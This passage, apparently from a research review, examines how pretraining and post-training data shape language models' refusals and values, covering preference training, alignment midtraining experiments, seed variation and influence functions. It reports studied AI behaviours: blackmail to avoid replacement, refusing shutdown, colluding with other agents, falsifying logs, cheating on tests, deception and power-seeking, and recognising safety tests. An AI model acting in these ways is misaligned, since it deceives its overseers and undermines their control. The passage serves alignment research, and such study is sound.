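To test this, they built a dataset with a wide value gap. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one reply that supported a position and one that opposed it. In one version of the dataset the supportive reply was always the preferred one, and in the other version the opposing reply was. The results for the smaller Llama model on immigration differed by algorithm:

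- DPO raised the supportive share by 0.53 when the data favoured support. When the data favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way and opposition did not become its main stance.
- SimPO raised the supportive share by 0.15 when the data favoured support.
- PPO changed almost nothing in either direction. Its objective includes a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

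Preference training can therefore change values if the data contrasts them, but how much depends on the algorithm and the model's state after SFT. The stage that matters most can also differ from one tendency to another. SFT determined most of the stances here, but in Huang and Cai's sycophancy study, the pattern of yielding often changed substantially between SFT and DPO.

These results make overwriting plausible, since a small dataset changed models' stances substantially in a few hundred steps. But Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, and they left separating the effects of pretraining and post-training to future work. They also asked models directly about their stances, the situation that SFT examples cover best. A model trained on WildChat may have learned to give balanced answers to political questions while keeping any leanings it would show when writing a story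 or making a hiring decision.

### A difference that appears only under further training

Two models can match on every test after SFT and still react differently to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro tried to produce such a pair. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy continued pretraining on 500 million tokens of one kind of text, about 1 per cent of the amount the model had already seen. Two copies received web text from differently filtered collections. The other four received mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and the governance of AI, or what the researchers call safety text. The safety text contains harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

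All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which showed refusals of harmful requests, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Each model's score was the share of harmful requests it refused, averaged over three benchmarks. A reply counted as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared near the beginning. A classifier that judges meaning agreed with this phrase matching in 97 to 99 per cent of cases.

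After SFT, the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2 per cent of harmful requests and the copy trained on ordinary web text refused 89.5 per cent. They were also about one point apart on capability and on following instructions. The DPO data rewarded helpfulness and did nothing to maintain refusal, so refusals then fell in both copies, but by different amounts. The next table shows the drops in percentage points, excluding test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. It includes a model that went straight to SFT with no extra pretraining.

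| Final pretraining text | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest (unsafe prompts) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

The safety copy started 1.3 points below the web copy and finished about 7 points above it, at roughly 64 per cent against 57 per cent. A developer who compared the two after SFT would have concluded that the safety text had no effect or was very slightly harmful.

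Extra training in general does not explain the result, because the second kind of web text and the mathematical text gave no protection. Exposure to refusals does not explain it either. The text about norms contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, but it helped only a little on two benchmarks and worsened results on the third. The synthetic educational text is harder to explain. It gave partial protection, and after DPO the copy trained on it had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the safety copy.

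The order of the text mattered too. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro trained two more copies on the same safety text and web text, in opposite orders. The average loss was about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 points when it came first, which was no better than with web text alone. Counting the safety text in the corpus would therefore not have predicted the outcome.

The same contrast appeared in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the safety and web copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both learned it about equally well, reaching 58.7 and 59.4 per cent accuracy, but the safety copy's refusal rate fell by 6.1 points and the web copy's by 16.9. On a second arithmetic task, the rates fell by 10.5 and 18.2 points. With Pythia, another 1-billion-parameter model, the safety copy's rate fell by 10.5 points after DPO and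 the web copy's by 25.3. The Pythia result is weaker evidence because the two copies already differed by almost 5 points after SFT.

How the safety text works is unknown. DPO moved the parameters of both copies by the same amount, so a smaller change to the safety copy doesn't explain the protection. The protection also had drawbacks, as the safety copy refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous and scored 0.9 points lower on capability tests. The effect may not extend beyond refusal, because tests for sycophancy and a range of persona traits gave results that changed with the scoring method and showed no consistent pattern.

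The effect also depended on the added text's share of pretraining. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens to later checkpoints of the same model, the protection fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training to 3.0 points after 504 billion and 0.5 points after 4 trillion, where the added text equalled 0.0125 per cent of earlier training. At the earliest checkpoint, 50 million added tokens still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none.

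The experiment's result is still relevant to large models, but its implications for them are limited. Olmo 3's midtraining stage is about 1.7 per cent of its pretraining data, which is above the share that worked in the experiment. However, only part of a real midtraining mix would concern safety, and nobody knows whether the same percentages apply to models hundreds of times larger. The repeated runs also varied only the seeds for SFT, DPO and evaluation, so they don't show how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the extra pretraining.

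### Reversion towards the base model

If post-training hides a tendency without removing it, more training might bring the tendency back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this should be expected, and call the property elasticity.

In this argument, a language model acts as a compression program. A model that predicts text well can also store it compactly, because a token with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, so predictable tokens take few bits. Training a model to predict several datasets is then equivalent to finding one code that compresses all of them. Because the model's capacity is limited, the best overall code favors the patterns in the largest dataset, where poor compression would add the most bits.

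Now consider a large pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller new dataset D₃, such as a few unsafe conversations. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well. The theorem compares how quickly this happens:

rate of change for D₂ ≈ k × rate of change for D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The bars stand for the size of each dataset, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. For Olmo 3, k is about 130 if all of its post-training data counts as alignment data. The effect of the alignment data would then fade roughly a hundred times faster than that of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same force stretches the softer spring much more.

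The theorem rests on assumptions that real training doesn't meet. It assumes a model is fitted to all three datasets together, but real models learn them one after another, and the order can matter. In the OLMo experiment, moving the safety text from last place to first changed the outcome considerably. The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and follow a particular statistical distribution. Ji and colleagues call the assumption about the distribution the main theoretical limitation, and add that cost prevented them from testing elasticity across a whole training process.

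The first of two kinds of experiment compared how hard it was to move a model forwards and backwards between three checkpoints saved during supervised fine-tuning. Moving forwards meant training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's replies, and moving backwards meant the reverse. Training loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Going backwards may also be easier for reasons unrelated to pretraining, because the later checkpoint has recently passed through the earlier one's state.

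In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of desirable text, either safe replies or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models fine-tuned on more desirable text started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial drop was steeper in larger models. Among checkpoints at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, it was also steeper in those with more pretraining.

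This fits elasticity, but it doesn't establish that the models were returning to their pretrained state. The scores measured how safe or positive the text was, not how closely the model resembled its base model. Training on unsafe replies will make any model less safe, and larger models may learn faster from the new examples. A better test would fine-tune an aligned model on neutral data and check whether tendencies specific to its own pretraining corpus return. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on different corpora could be used for such a test.

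Nor does later training always undo alignment quickly. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to make four models safer in simulated tasks with tools, and then used DPO again to make them more helpful. A safe model in these tasks checks before it acts. If a user asks it to free up disk space, for example, it finds out which files matter before deleting any. Plaut measured persistence as

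(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) ÷ (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

On average, 84 per cent of the gain from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. This was a milder test than fine-tuning on unsafe replies, because helpfulness and safety are not opposites in these tasks and DPO keeps a model close to its starting point. Both stages also took place after pretraining. Still, dataset size alone doesn't explain why the effects of so little safety training lasted so well.

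### Behaviour that later training masks

A tendency can also survive inside a model but rarely show in its behaviour. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained to reason at length on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Such models often become less safe than ordinary assistants. One 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to 45 per cent of the prompts in one benchmark and 29 per cent in another.

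The researchers first added a few examples of safe behaviour to the prompt, which reduced these rates to 23 and 1 per cent without further training. Accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, from 92 to 81 per cent. This trade-off suggested that the habit of reasoning through every request might be suppressing an existing tendency to refuse.

To test this idea, the researchers ranked the network's weights by importance for reasoning problems and for a set of safety examples, then removed those that ranked high for reasoning but not for safety. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful replies. Removing a random 20 per cent of the weights had no such effect. The researchers then trained the original model to match the pruned model's internal activations on harmful prompts. After 300 training steps, its harmful replies fell from 45 to 1 per cent on the first benchmark, while its mathematics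 score fell by only one point. The same procedure reduced harmful replies in a medical model from 66 to 6 per cent.

It's unlikely that 300 small updates could build a refusal system from nothing, particularly since the training data contained harmful prompts but no example refusals, so the result supports the view that the ability to refuse was still there. But the test was biased towards safe results, because the pruning deliberately spared the weights that mattered for safety, and Li, Si and colleagues chose how much to prune by checking which settings gave safe results on one of the benchmarks they report. A prompt containing examples of safe behaviour may also teach the model how to behave, rather than uncover an old tendency.

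The experiment didn't vary the pretraining data either, and some of the models had been through safety training before they learned to reason, so the hidden behaviour could come from post-training. The experiment is relevant to pretraining by analogy. If reasoning training can hide a model's refusals without removing them, then supervised fine-tuning could do the same to a tendency learned from the pretraining data, and an ordinary test of the assistant would not find it.

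### What a null result after one recipe can establish

If base models trained on two different corpora show no difference after the same post-training, the first thing to check is whether the experiment could have detected one. In the OLMo experiment, the safety text gave an average protection of 3.0 points at 504 billion tokens, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three seeds. The usual 95 per cent interval for that average runs from about −8 to 14 points, which includes both zero and the 9.1 points found at the earlier checkpoint.

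A test can also be too easy to show a difference between models. At 4 trillion tokens, both OLMo copies still refused more than 99 per cent of AdvBench prompts after DPO, so that benchmark could not have revealed a difference in either direction. The developer would need harder prompts before treating the similar scores as informative.

If the test is precise and has room to show a difference, the null result applies only to the recipe, stage and situations tested. The developer can check whether it holds more widely without pretraining another model. They can apply a second recipe to both base models, which would reveal the interaction in the invented example. They can give both assistants the same small amount of further training and compare how much each one changes, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did. They can also test the assistants in stories, long tasks and other settings that the SFT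 data didn't cover. Post-training takes far less time than pretraining, so these checks are practical for a developer who already has both base models.

When a careful test finds no difference between assistants whose pretraining data differed, how much more testing is worthwhile depends on what will happen to the model. If the developer will release one assistant, made with the post-training recipe already tested, and nobody will train it further, that result is enough for practical purposes, even if some difference remains inside the network. It isn't enough if the developer plans to reuse the base model for several releases or publish its weights for others to fine-tune, because later recipes may bring out a difference that the first one didn't.

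## Experiments that change early training data and hold the rest fixed

The most direct way to measure how pretraining data affects a model's values is to train a second model on different data and compare the two, but that second model is usually missing. Two studies have made this comparison by varying early training text about how AI systems behave. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs sharply reduced misaligned choices, and that most of the reduction survived post-training. OpenAI added documents from the same collection to a larger model's training data and found little consistent difference in how the finished versions behaved in conversations or in tasks with tools. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies mostly tested different things. Each study trained only one model per condition, which limits what either can establish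 about small effects.

### Four corpora with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining mix included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so every model had practised the format of the later test. The study compared four corpora: a baseline of unfiltered text, a filtered version, the unfiltered text plus documents about misaligned AIs, and the unfiltered text plus documents about aligned AIs.

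The filter used a list of words. It removed any document containing certain terms, including "HAL 9000", the names of AI companies and technical words such as "transformer". It removed other documents only if they combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills". The researchers adjusted the list until it caught all 230 documents that they had labelled as showing AIs or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people. They accepted many false alarms to achieve this, and the filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. The filtered model's training data therefore lacked a good deal of harmless writing about software, science and the military, as well as stories about dangerous machines.

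Language models wrote the added documents, which were based on 2,671 of the 4,174 test scenarios. These scenarios came from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI risk. For each one, the models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents were written as news reports, research papers, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. Each set made up about 1 per cent of the corpus it was added to, or 5.5 billion tokens. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook on AI safety. The researchers generated no documents for these, so they could check whether an effect extended beyond the situations in the added text.

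The conditions matched closely but not exactly. The baseline was a model pretrained with the same recipe for an earlier project, and the models with added text were trained on their data in a different order. The comparison therefore includes some chance variation between training runs as well as the effect of the added text.

### Misaligned choices before and after post-training

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model picked the misaligned action. The last two columns are for models after SFT and DPO, which were given a prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

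| Corpus | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Finished model, article questions | Finished model, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misalignment text added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Alignment text added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Adding alignment text had the largest effect on the base models, reducing misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent on the article questions and from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions. Filtering reduced them to 31 and 22 per cent respectively. Adding misalignment text raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions and did not change it on the textbook questions.

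Post-training reduced the gap between the alignment model and the baseline from about 36 points to 24, because the baseline improved while the alignment model's score stayed the same. Without the system prompt, the alignment model's score even rose to 13 per cent. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in their post-training data, which mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the test scenarios concerned deception, power-seeking and loss of control. Giving both models the same post-training was therefore a fairly mild test of whether the added documents' effects would persist, since it included little that would directly oppose or replace what those documents had taught.

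The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, which pulls scores towards 50 per cent. Some of its 45 per cent baseline score may therefore reflect this tendency rather than a preference for misaligned actions. This can't explain all the results, because two other models scored 67 and 74 per cent after late training on misalignment text. The questions are also clear enough for a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

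With the same system prompt, the released assistants OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B had low misalignment scores, 7.7 and 13.3 per cent, without being trained on the synthetic documents. These models differ from the experimental ones in many other ways, including much longer pretraining. The experiment shows that the documents lowered the misalignment score of one kind of model trained with one recipe, but not how much they would lower the score of a model with better training overall.

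### Timing, fiction and further fine-tuning

A simple explanation of the main result is that a model prompted to act as an AI behaves like the AIs in its training text. Tice and colleagues call the harmful version of this "self-fulfilling misalignment". If this were the whole explanation, the model with added misalignment text should have remained the worst, but it finished 13 points below the baseline on the article questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with toxic text in the previous section, exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to suppress.

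However, the effect of the misalignment text depended on when the model saw it. Tice and colleagues also trained one model that saw the documents only in midtraining and another that saw them only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. These two models had scored 67 and 74 per cent as base models. After post-training with the same system prompt, they still chose the misaligned action about 42 and 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline, whereas the model that saw misalignment text throughout training did better than the baseline.

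The first of these models' rate of misaligned choices fell substantially within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misalignment documents in its data hadn't changed. The researchers looked for a mistake in their set-up that would explain the drop and found no obvious one.

Late insertion worked about as well for alignment text as insertion throughout, at least when it came at the very end:

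| When the model saw the alignment text | Base model | Finished model, no system prompt | Finished model, helpful-honest-harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Final billion tokens only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

The final-stage version needed only about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, less than a tenth of the amount used throughout training. This agrees with the OLMo experiment in the previous section, where safety text protected refusals only if it came last. But the midtraining version doesn't fit a trend in either direction. It was trained on the same documents as the final-stage version, yet did worse after post-training than both of the others. The difference may have a systematic cause, or it may be chance variation in one training run.

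The kind of document also mattered. In a separate comparison, the researchers tried two collections of fiction. One was public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The other was 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token. Both collections were much less effective than the synthetic documents at reducing misaligned choices. Much of a long story is plot and scenery, so the fiction may contain less information about how an AI should behave. Or the synthetic documents may have worked because they closely resembled the test. Tice and colleagues consider both explanations, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

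To test for elasticity, they also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' scores mostly stayed where post-training had left them and did not drift back towards those of the base models. An early draft of the study had reported a clear return to earlier rates after less fine-tuning, but the researchers dropped that claim when longer training didn't support it. The final result is evidence against elasticity for this kind of fine-tuning, although training on harmful examples might give a different result.

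Other tests suggest that the added text had a fairly narrow effect. The models hardly differed on questionnaires about the Big Five personality traits. The filtered base model scored higher than the baseline on narcissism and similar traits, perhaps because it had learned too little about AI systems to answer in character, so its answers were closer to random. Alignment text also did not prevent emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. All four models developed it after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and none of the four corpora protected against it consistently.

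### OpenAI's experiment with a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a model closer to commercial practice. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues started with a model that had been through standard pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs, or about 340 million tokens, and another on 230,000 of those about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents.

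As expected, the alignment copy did best on the scenarios from the original study, followed by the untreated copy and then the misalignment copy. The gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which are slightly less similar to the training documents.

The researchers then ran seven tests based on conversations, including whether a model followed OpenAI's published rules of conduct, whether it deceived users in situations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, and whether it would blackmail a person to avoid being replaced. The alignment and misalignment copies scored similarly on five of the seven. The alignment copy did better on the blackmail test, and the misalignment copy did better on a set of difficult dilemmas about long-term human well-being.

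The results were also mixed in agentic tests, where a model works through a task with tools. In some, the model could secretly break rules, and in others, it could pass programming problems only by cheating. The alignment copy did best at not colluding with another agent and not falsifying logs, but worst on a task that involved checking a long document. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

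In the conversation tests, both treated copies did at least as well as the untreated one. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, however the AIs in the documents behave. But the untreated copy had no extra training at this stage, so training on any 340 million tokens might have produced some of the improvement. A fourth copy trained on unrelated text would have distinguished between these explanations. The comparison between the alignment and misalignment copies doesn't have this problem, and neither copy did consistently better outside the original scenarios.

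Korbak and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They note that they tried only one type of document, that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that text introduced earlier in training might have a more lasting effect. They also warn that documents about AI safety could teach a model to recognise safety tests. An apparent improvement might then come from recognising the tests rather than from behaving better outside them.

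### Why the results might differ

The studies differ in so many respects that no single one can be isolated as the cause.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens after pretraining |
| Ordinary text mixed in | Yes | No |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety examples | SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, without safety examples |
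| Reasoning before answering in tests | No | Yes |
| Main tests | Two-option scenarios | The same scenarios, conversations and agentic tasks |

The most important difference is probably in the tests. Both studies found an effect on short written dilemmas, but only OpenAI tested models on long tasks with tools. Both sets of results could well be right. The documents describe what AIs do when facing a particular choice, so they could easily teach a model which option an AI would pick without changing how it acts when nobody lays out the options. The weak effects on personality, fiction-based training and emergent misalignment in the first study fit this reading.

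The amount of text might also matter. In the OLMo experiment, safety text became less protective as its share of all pretraining data fell, and a commercial model has probably been trained on far more than 500 billion tokens. But OpenAI's documents came in one unmixed block after pretraining, which should have made them more influential than the same number of documents scattered through the web text.

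Later training is another candidate, and a newer study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), varied it directly. The researchers trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world where AI clerks assign trading ships. In one set of documents the clerks follow a charter of fairness rules that never mentions cost, and in the other they choose the cheapest option. The researchers also trained a control model on unrelated text. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflict.

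The early documents had a large effect when the fine-tuning examples did not favour either motive. In the largest model, 190 million tokens about the charter led to charter-following choices 90 per cent of the time, and the same amount about profit led to profitable choices 92 per cent of the time. The effect was much weaker when just 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent, and the preference for profit fell from 92 to 46 per cent.

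This might help explain why the effect Tice and colleagues found persisted. Their post-training included little about deception or power-seeking, so it did little to settle how the model would behave in those areas. A developer whose fine-tuning data happened to reward self-serving behaviour might see much less of the benefit.

Baines and colleagues also replaced fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning (RL). When the model answered without reasoning first, charter documents had an advantage over control documents of 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 after RL, even though the assignments were ambiguous between the two motives in both cases. This is consistent with OpenAI's weak results after RL. However, when the model reasoned before answering, RL reduced a moderate advantage only slightly. OpenAI's models also reasoned, and they kept their differences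 on the written scenarios throughout RL. On present evidence, RL therefore can't fully explain OpenAI's weak results.

In the charter experiment, the model that had switched to profit still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed it. Some of the models that reasoned aloud quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Questions about a model's principles can therefore still show an effect of early text after that effect has disappeared from the model's decisions. This may have happened with OpenAI's multiple-choice scenarios.

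Early documents also worked less well for rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. The charter documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. The improvement shrank when the documents described the rules without showing an AI applying them. This matters because developers hope that early text will cover situations they can't demonstrate later.

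Other work supports both sides. The benefits of Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through RL. Baines and colleagues cite a study by Cho and colleagues in which similar documents helped in several settings, but less when a model had to resist active pressure. Like the two main studies, the charter experiment mostly used one training run per condition, so the exact percentages could change if someone repeated it.

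### What one run per condition can show

Tice and colleagues report small error bars, usually 1 or 2 percentage points. These show how much a model's score varied across the eight versions of the prompt, not how much it would vary if the researchers retrained the model with another seed.

Suppose that runs on the same corpus, differing only in their seeds, have misalignment scores with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. This figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured it for these models. When a researcher compares two single runs, chance affects both scores, so the standard error of the difference is

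√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

By convention, an observed difference counts as clear if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, or about 11 points here. The next table applies this threshold to the main results on the article questions.

| Change from the unfiltered model | Difference in points | Difference divided by 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment text, base model | +6.1 | 1.1 |
| Filtering, base model | −13.8 | 2.4 |
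| Alignment text, base model | −35.5 | 6.2 |
| Misalignment text, finished model | −12.6 | 2.2 |
| Alignment text, finished model | −24.2 | 4.2 |

With this amount of variation, the 6-point increase from misalignment text could easily be due to chance. The 36-point reduction from alignment text is clear, and would remain so unless the standard deviation between seeds reached about 13 points. The effect of filtering and the surprising improvement in the finished misalignment model both narrowly pass the conventional threshold for statistical significance. But the study made many such comparisons, so one or two would probably pass by chance even if the text had no effect.

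The evidence for alignment text is also better than a single pair of runs suggests. The researchers trained six models with added alignment text, using filtered or unfiltered data and adding the text at one of three times. All six base models made misaligned choices less than 10 per cent of the time. Some share a pretraining run, so they aren't six independent repetitions, but two were trained in separate runs with the text included from the start. The models trained on unfiltered data with the text added late began from the same pretrained checkpoint as the baseline, so differences between pretraining seeds can't explain their lower rates of misaligned choices.

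To resolve a small effect, a researcher needs several runs on each corpus. With n runs per corpus, the standard error falls to σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The usual target is an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d at the 5 per cent significance level, which requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of passing it. For a 6-point effect and a standard deviation of 4 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 16 / 36, or about 7 runs per corpus. The researcher would therefore have to train 14 models to test whether misalignment text raised the rate by 6 points. If the standard deviation also had to be estimated from those runs, each corpus would need eight or nine. For a 36-point effect, the formula gives less than one run per corpus, but a researcher with only one run per corpus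 would need to get the standard deviation from another source.

The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from OpenAI's null results. If scores on the agentic tests varied by 4 points between seeds, two single runs with identical scores would be compatible with a true difference of up to 11 points in either direction. Averaging over many tests reduces the noise from individual tests, but it can't remove a difference between runs that affects every test. Chance would produce the inconsistent signs across tests if the documents had no effect, but it could also produce them if the effect was small.

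### Measured variation between seeds

Researchers have measured seed variation mostly in small models and mostly for capabilities. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs, has ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally consistent from seed to seed, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in training loss and lower final scores. Anyone who picked two of those ten runs at random to compare two corpora would have had more than a one-in-three chance of including at least one of these two.

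Models with similar average scores also disagreed on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. It settled at about 0.5. If value tests behave the same way, the overall rate of misaligned choices could be stable across seeds even though the models make those choices in different scenarios.

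Tice and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect training to be stable. It supports that expectation for accuracy, but scores for gender bias, the measures closest to values, varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests were too small and poorly made to measure bias reliably, so the models' actual biases may have varied less. Either way, researchers would need more training runs to compare two corpora with such a test than to compare them on accuracy.

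Tice and colleagues' own results also suggest noticeable variation between runs. The model with alignment text added to unfiltered data scored 11 points below the baseline on both an easy science test and a test of physical common sense. When they added the text to filtered data, neither score fell relative to the filtered model, but the score on school mathematics fell by 11 points. The text may have interacted with the filtering in some complicated way, but it seems at least as likely that the losses came partly from differences between runs.

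Using the same seed for both corpora doesn't eliminate random variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained sets of five models with 300 million parameters each, varying the starting parameters, the data order or both. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source of randomness alone therefore produced nearly as much variation as both together. Changing the corpus necessarily changes the sequence of documents, so some of this variation remains even if the two runs begin with identical parameters.

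Small effects can change direction from one random seed to the next. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether an initial stage of training on artificial data helps later language learning. Across seeds, the apparent effect of this stage on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the baseline alone varied by 1.6 points. A single pair of runs could therefore have suggested either that the artificial data helped or that it hurt.

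Post-training also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model repeatedly with the same data and settings but different seeds. Its benchmark of about 1,000 questions had a sampling error of 3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Itzhak and colleagues found moderate variation between fine-tuning seeds in their tests of cognitive bias, and somewhat less on a knowledge exam. Averaging over three seeds recovered most of the patterns in the original models. In the OLMo refusal experiment, the protective effect of safety text had a standard deviation of 4.5 points at one checkpoint, even though the researchers varied only the seeds after pretraining. The assumed 5.7 points for a difference between two full runs is therefore not especially pessimistic.

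Repeating large training runs with different seeds takes too much compute, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the spread of scores across the last few checkpoints of a single run. Tice and colleagues reported scores for checkpoints throughout midtraining, which can reveal whether a final score is unusually high or low by chance. But successive checkpoints share the same starting parameters and nearly all of their training history, so their scores may be steady at the end even if the run took an unusual course early on.

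These experiments are more practical to repeat when the documents are inserted late in pretraining. Fourteen runs that each add a final billion tokens to one shared checkpoint would use 14 billion tokens of further pretraining, compared with 550 billion for a single full run, though each would still need its own post-training. Researchers could then measure the variation due to the final documents and everything after them, precisely enough to test a 6-point effect if seeds varied by about 4 points. They would still need at least a few repetitions from independently pretrained models to learn how much the effect depends on the shared checkpoint.

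## How training-data attribution scores individual documents

Training-data attribution replaces retraining the model once per document with a calculation. Most methods use gradients from a single training run to give each document a score. The score estimates how some behaviour of the model would change if the document had more weight in training, less weight or none.

### Text that resembles an output and text that caused it

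Searching the corpus for text that resembles the output takes less compute, but it doesn't show how training data shaped that output. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, which concerns how training data shaped a behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared two methods of retrieving passages for 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. One was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, and the other was TrackStar, their own gradient-based method. BM25's top ten passages included one that stated the fact in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for TrackStar.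 The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on each passage. This raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 per cent for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 per cent for BM25's.

The passages that most influenced the model often did not state the fact it was completing. When the model completed a sentence about where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the passage TrackStar ranked highest was a biography of a professor whose first name was Alemayehu. The name may have helped the model guess an Ethiopian city. This mismatch shrank in larger models and with longer training, but it did not disappear.

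The same distinction applies to behaviour that reflects values. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-scoring texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top-scoring texts included a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew and another of a man dying of thirst in a desert. A word search would probably have missed the desert scene. The reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they calculated the scores on pretrained models, so the scores leave out any effect of fine-tuning.

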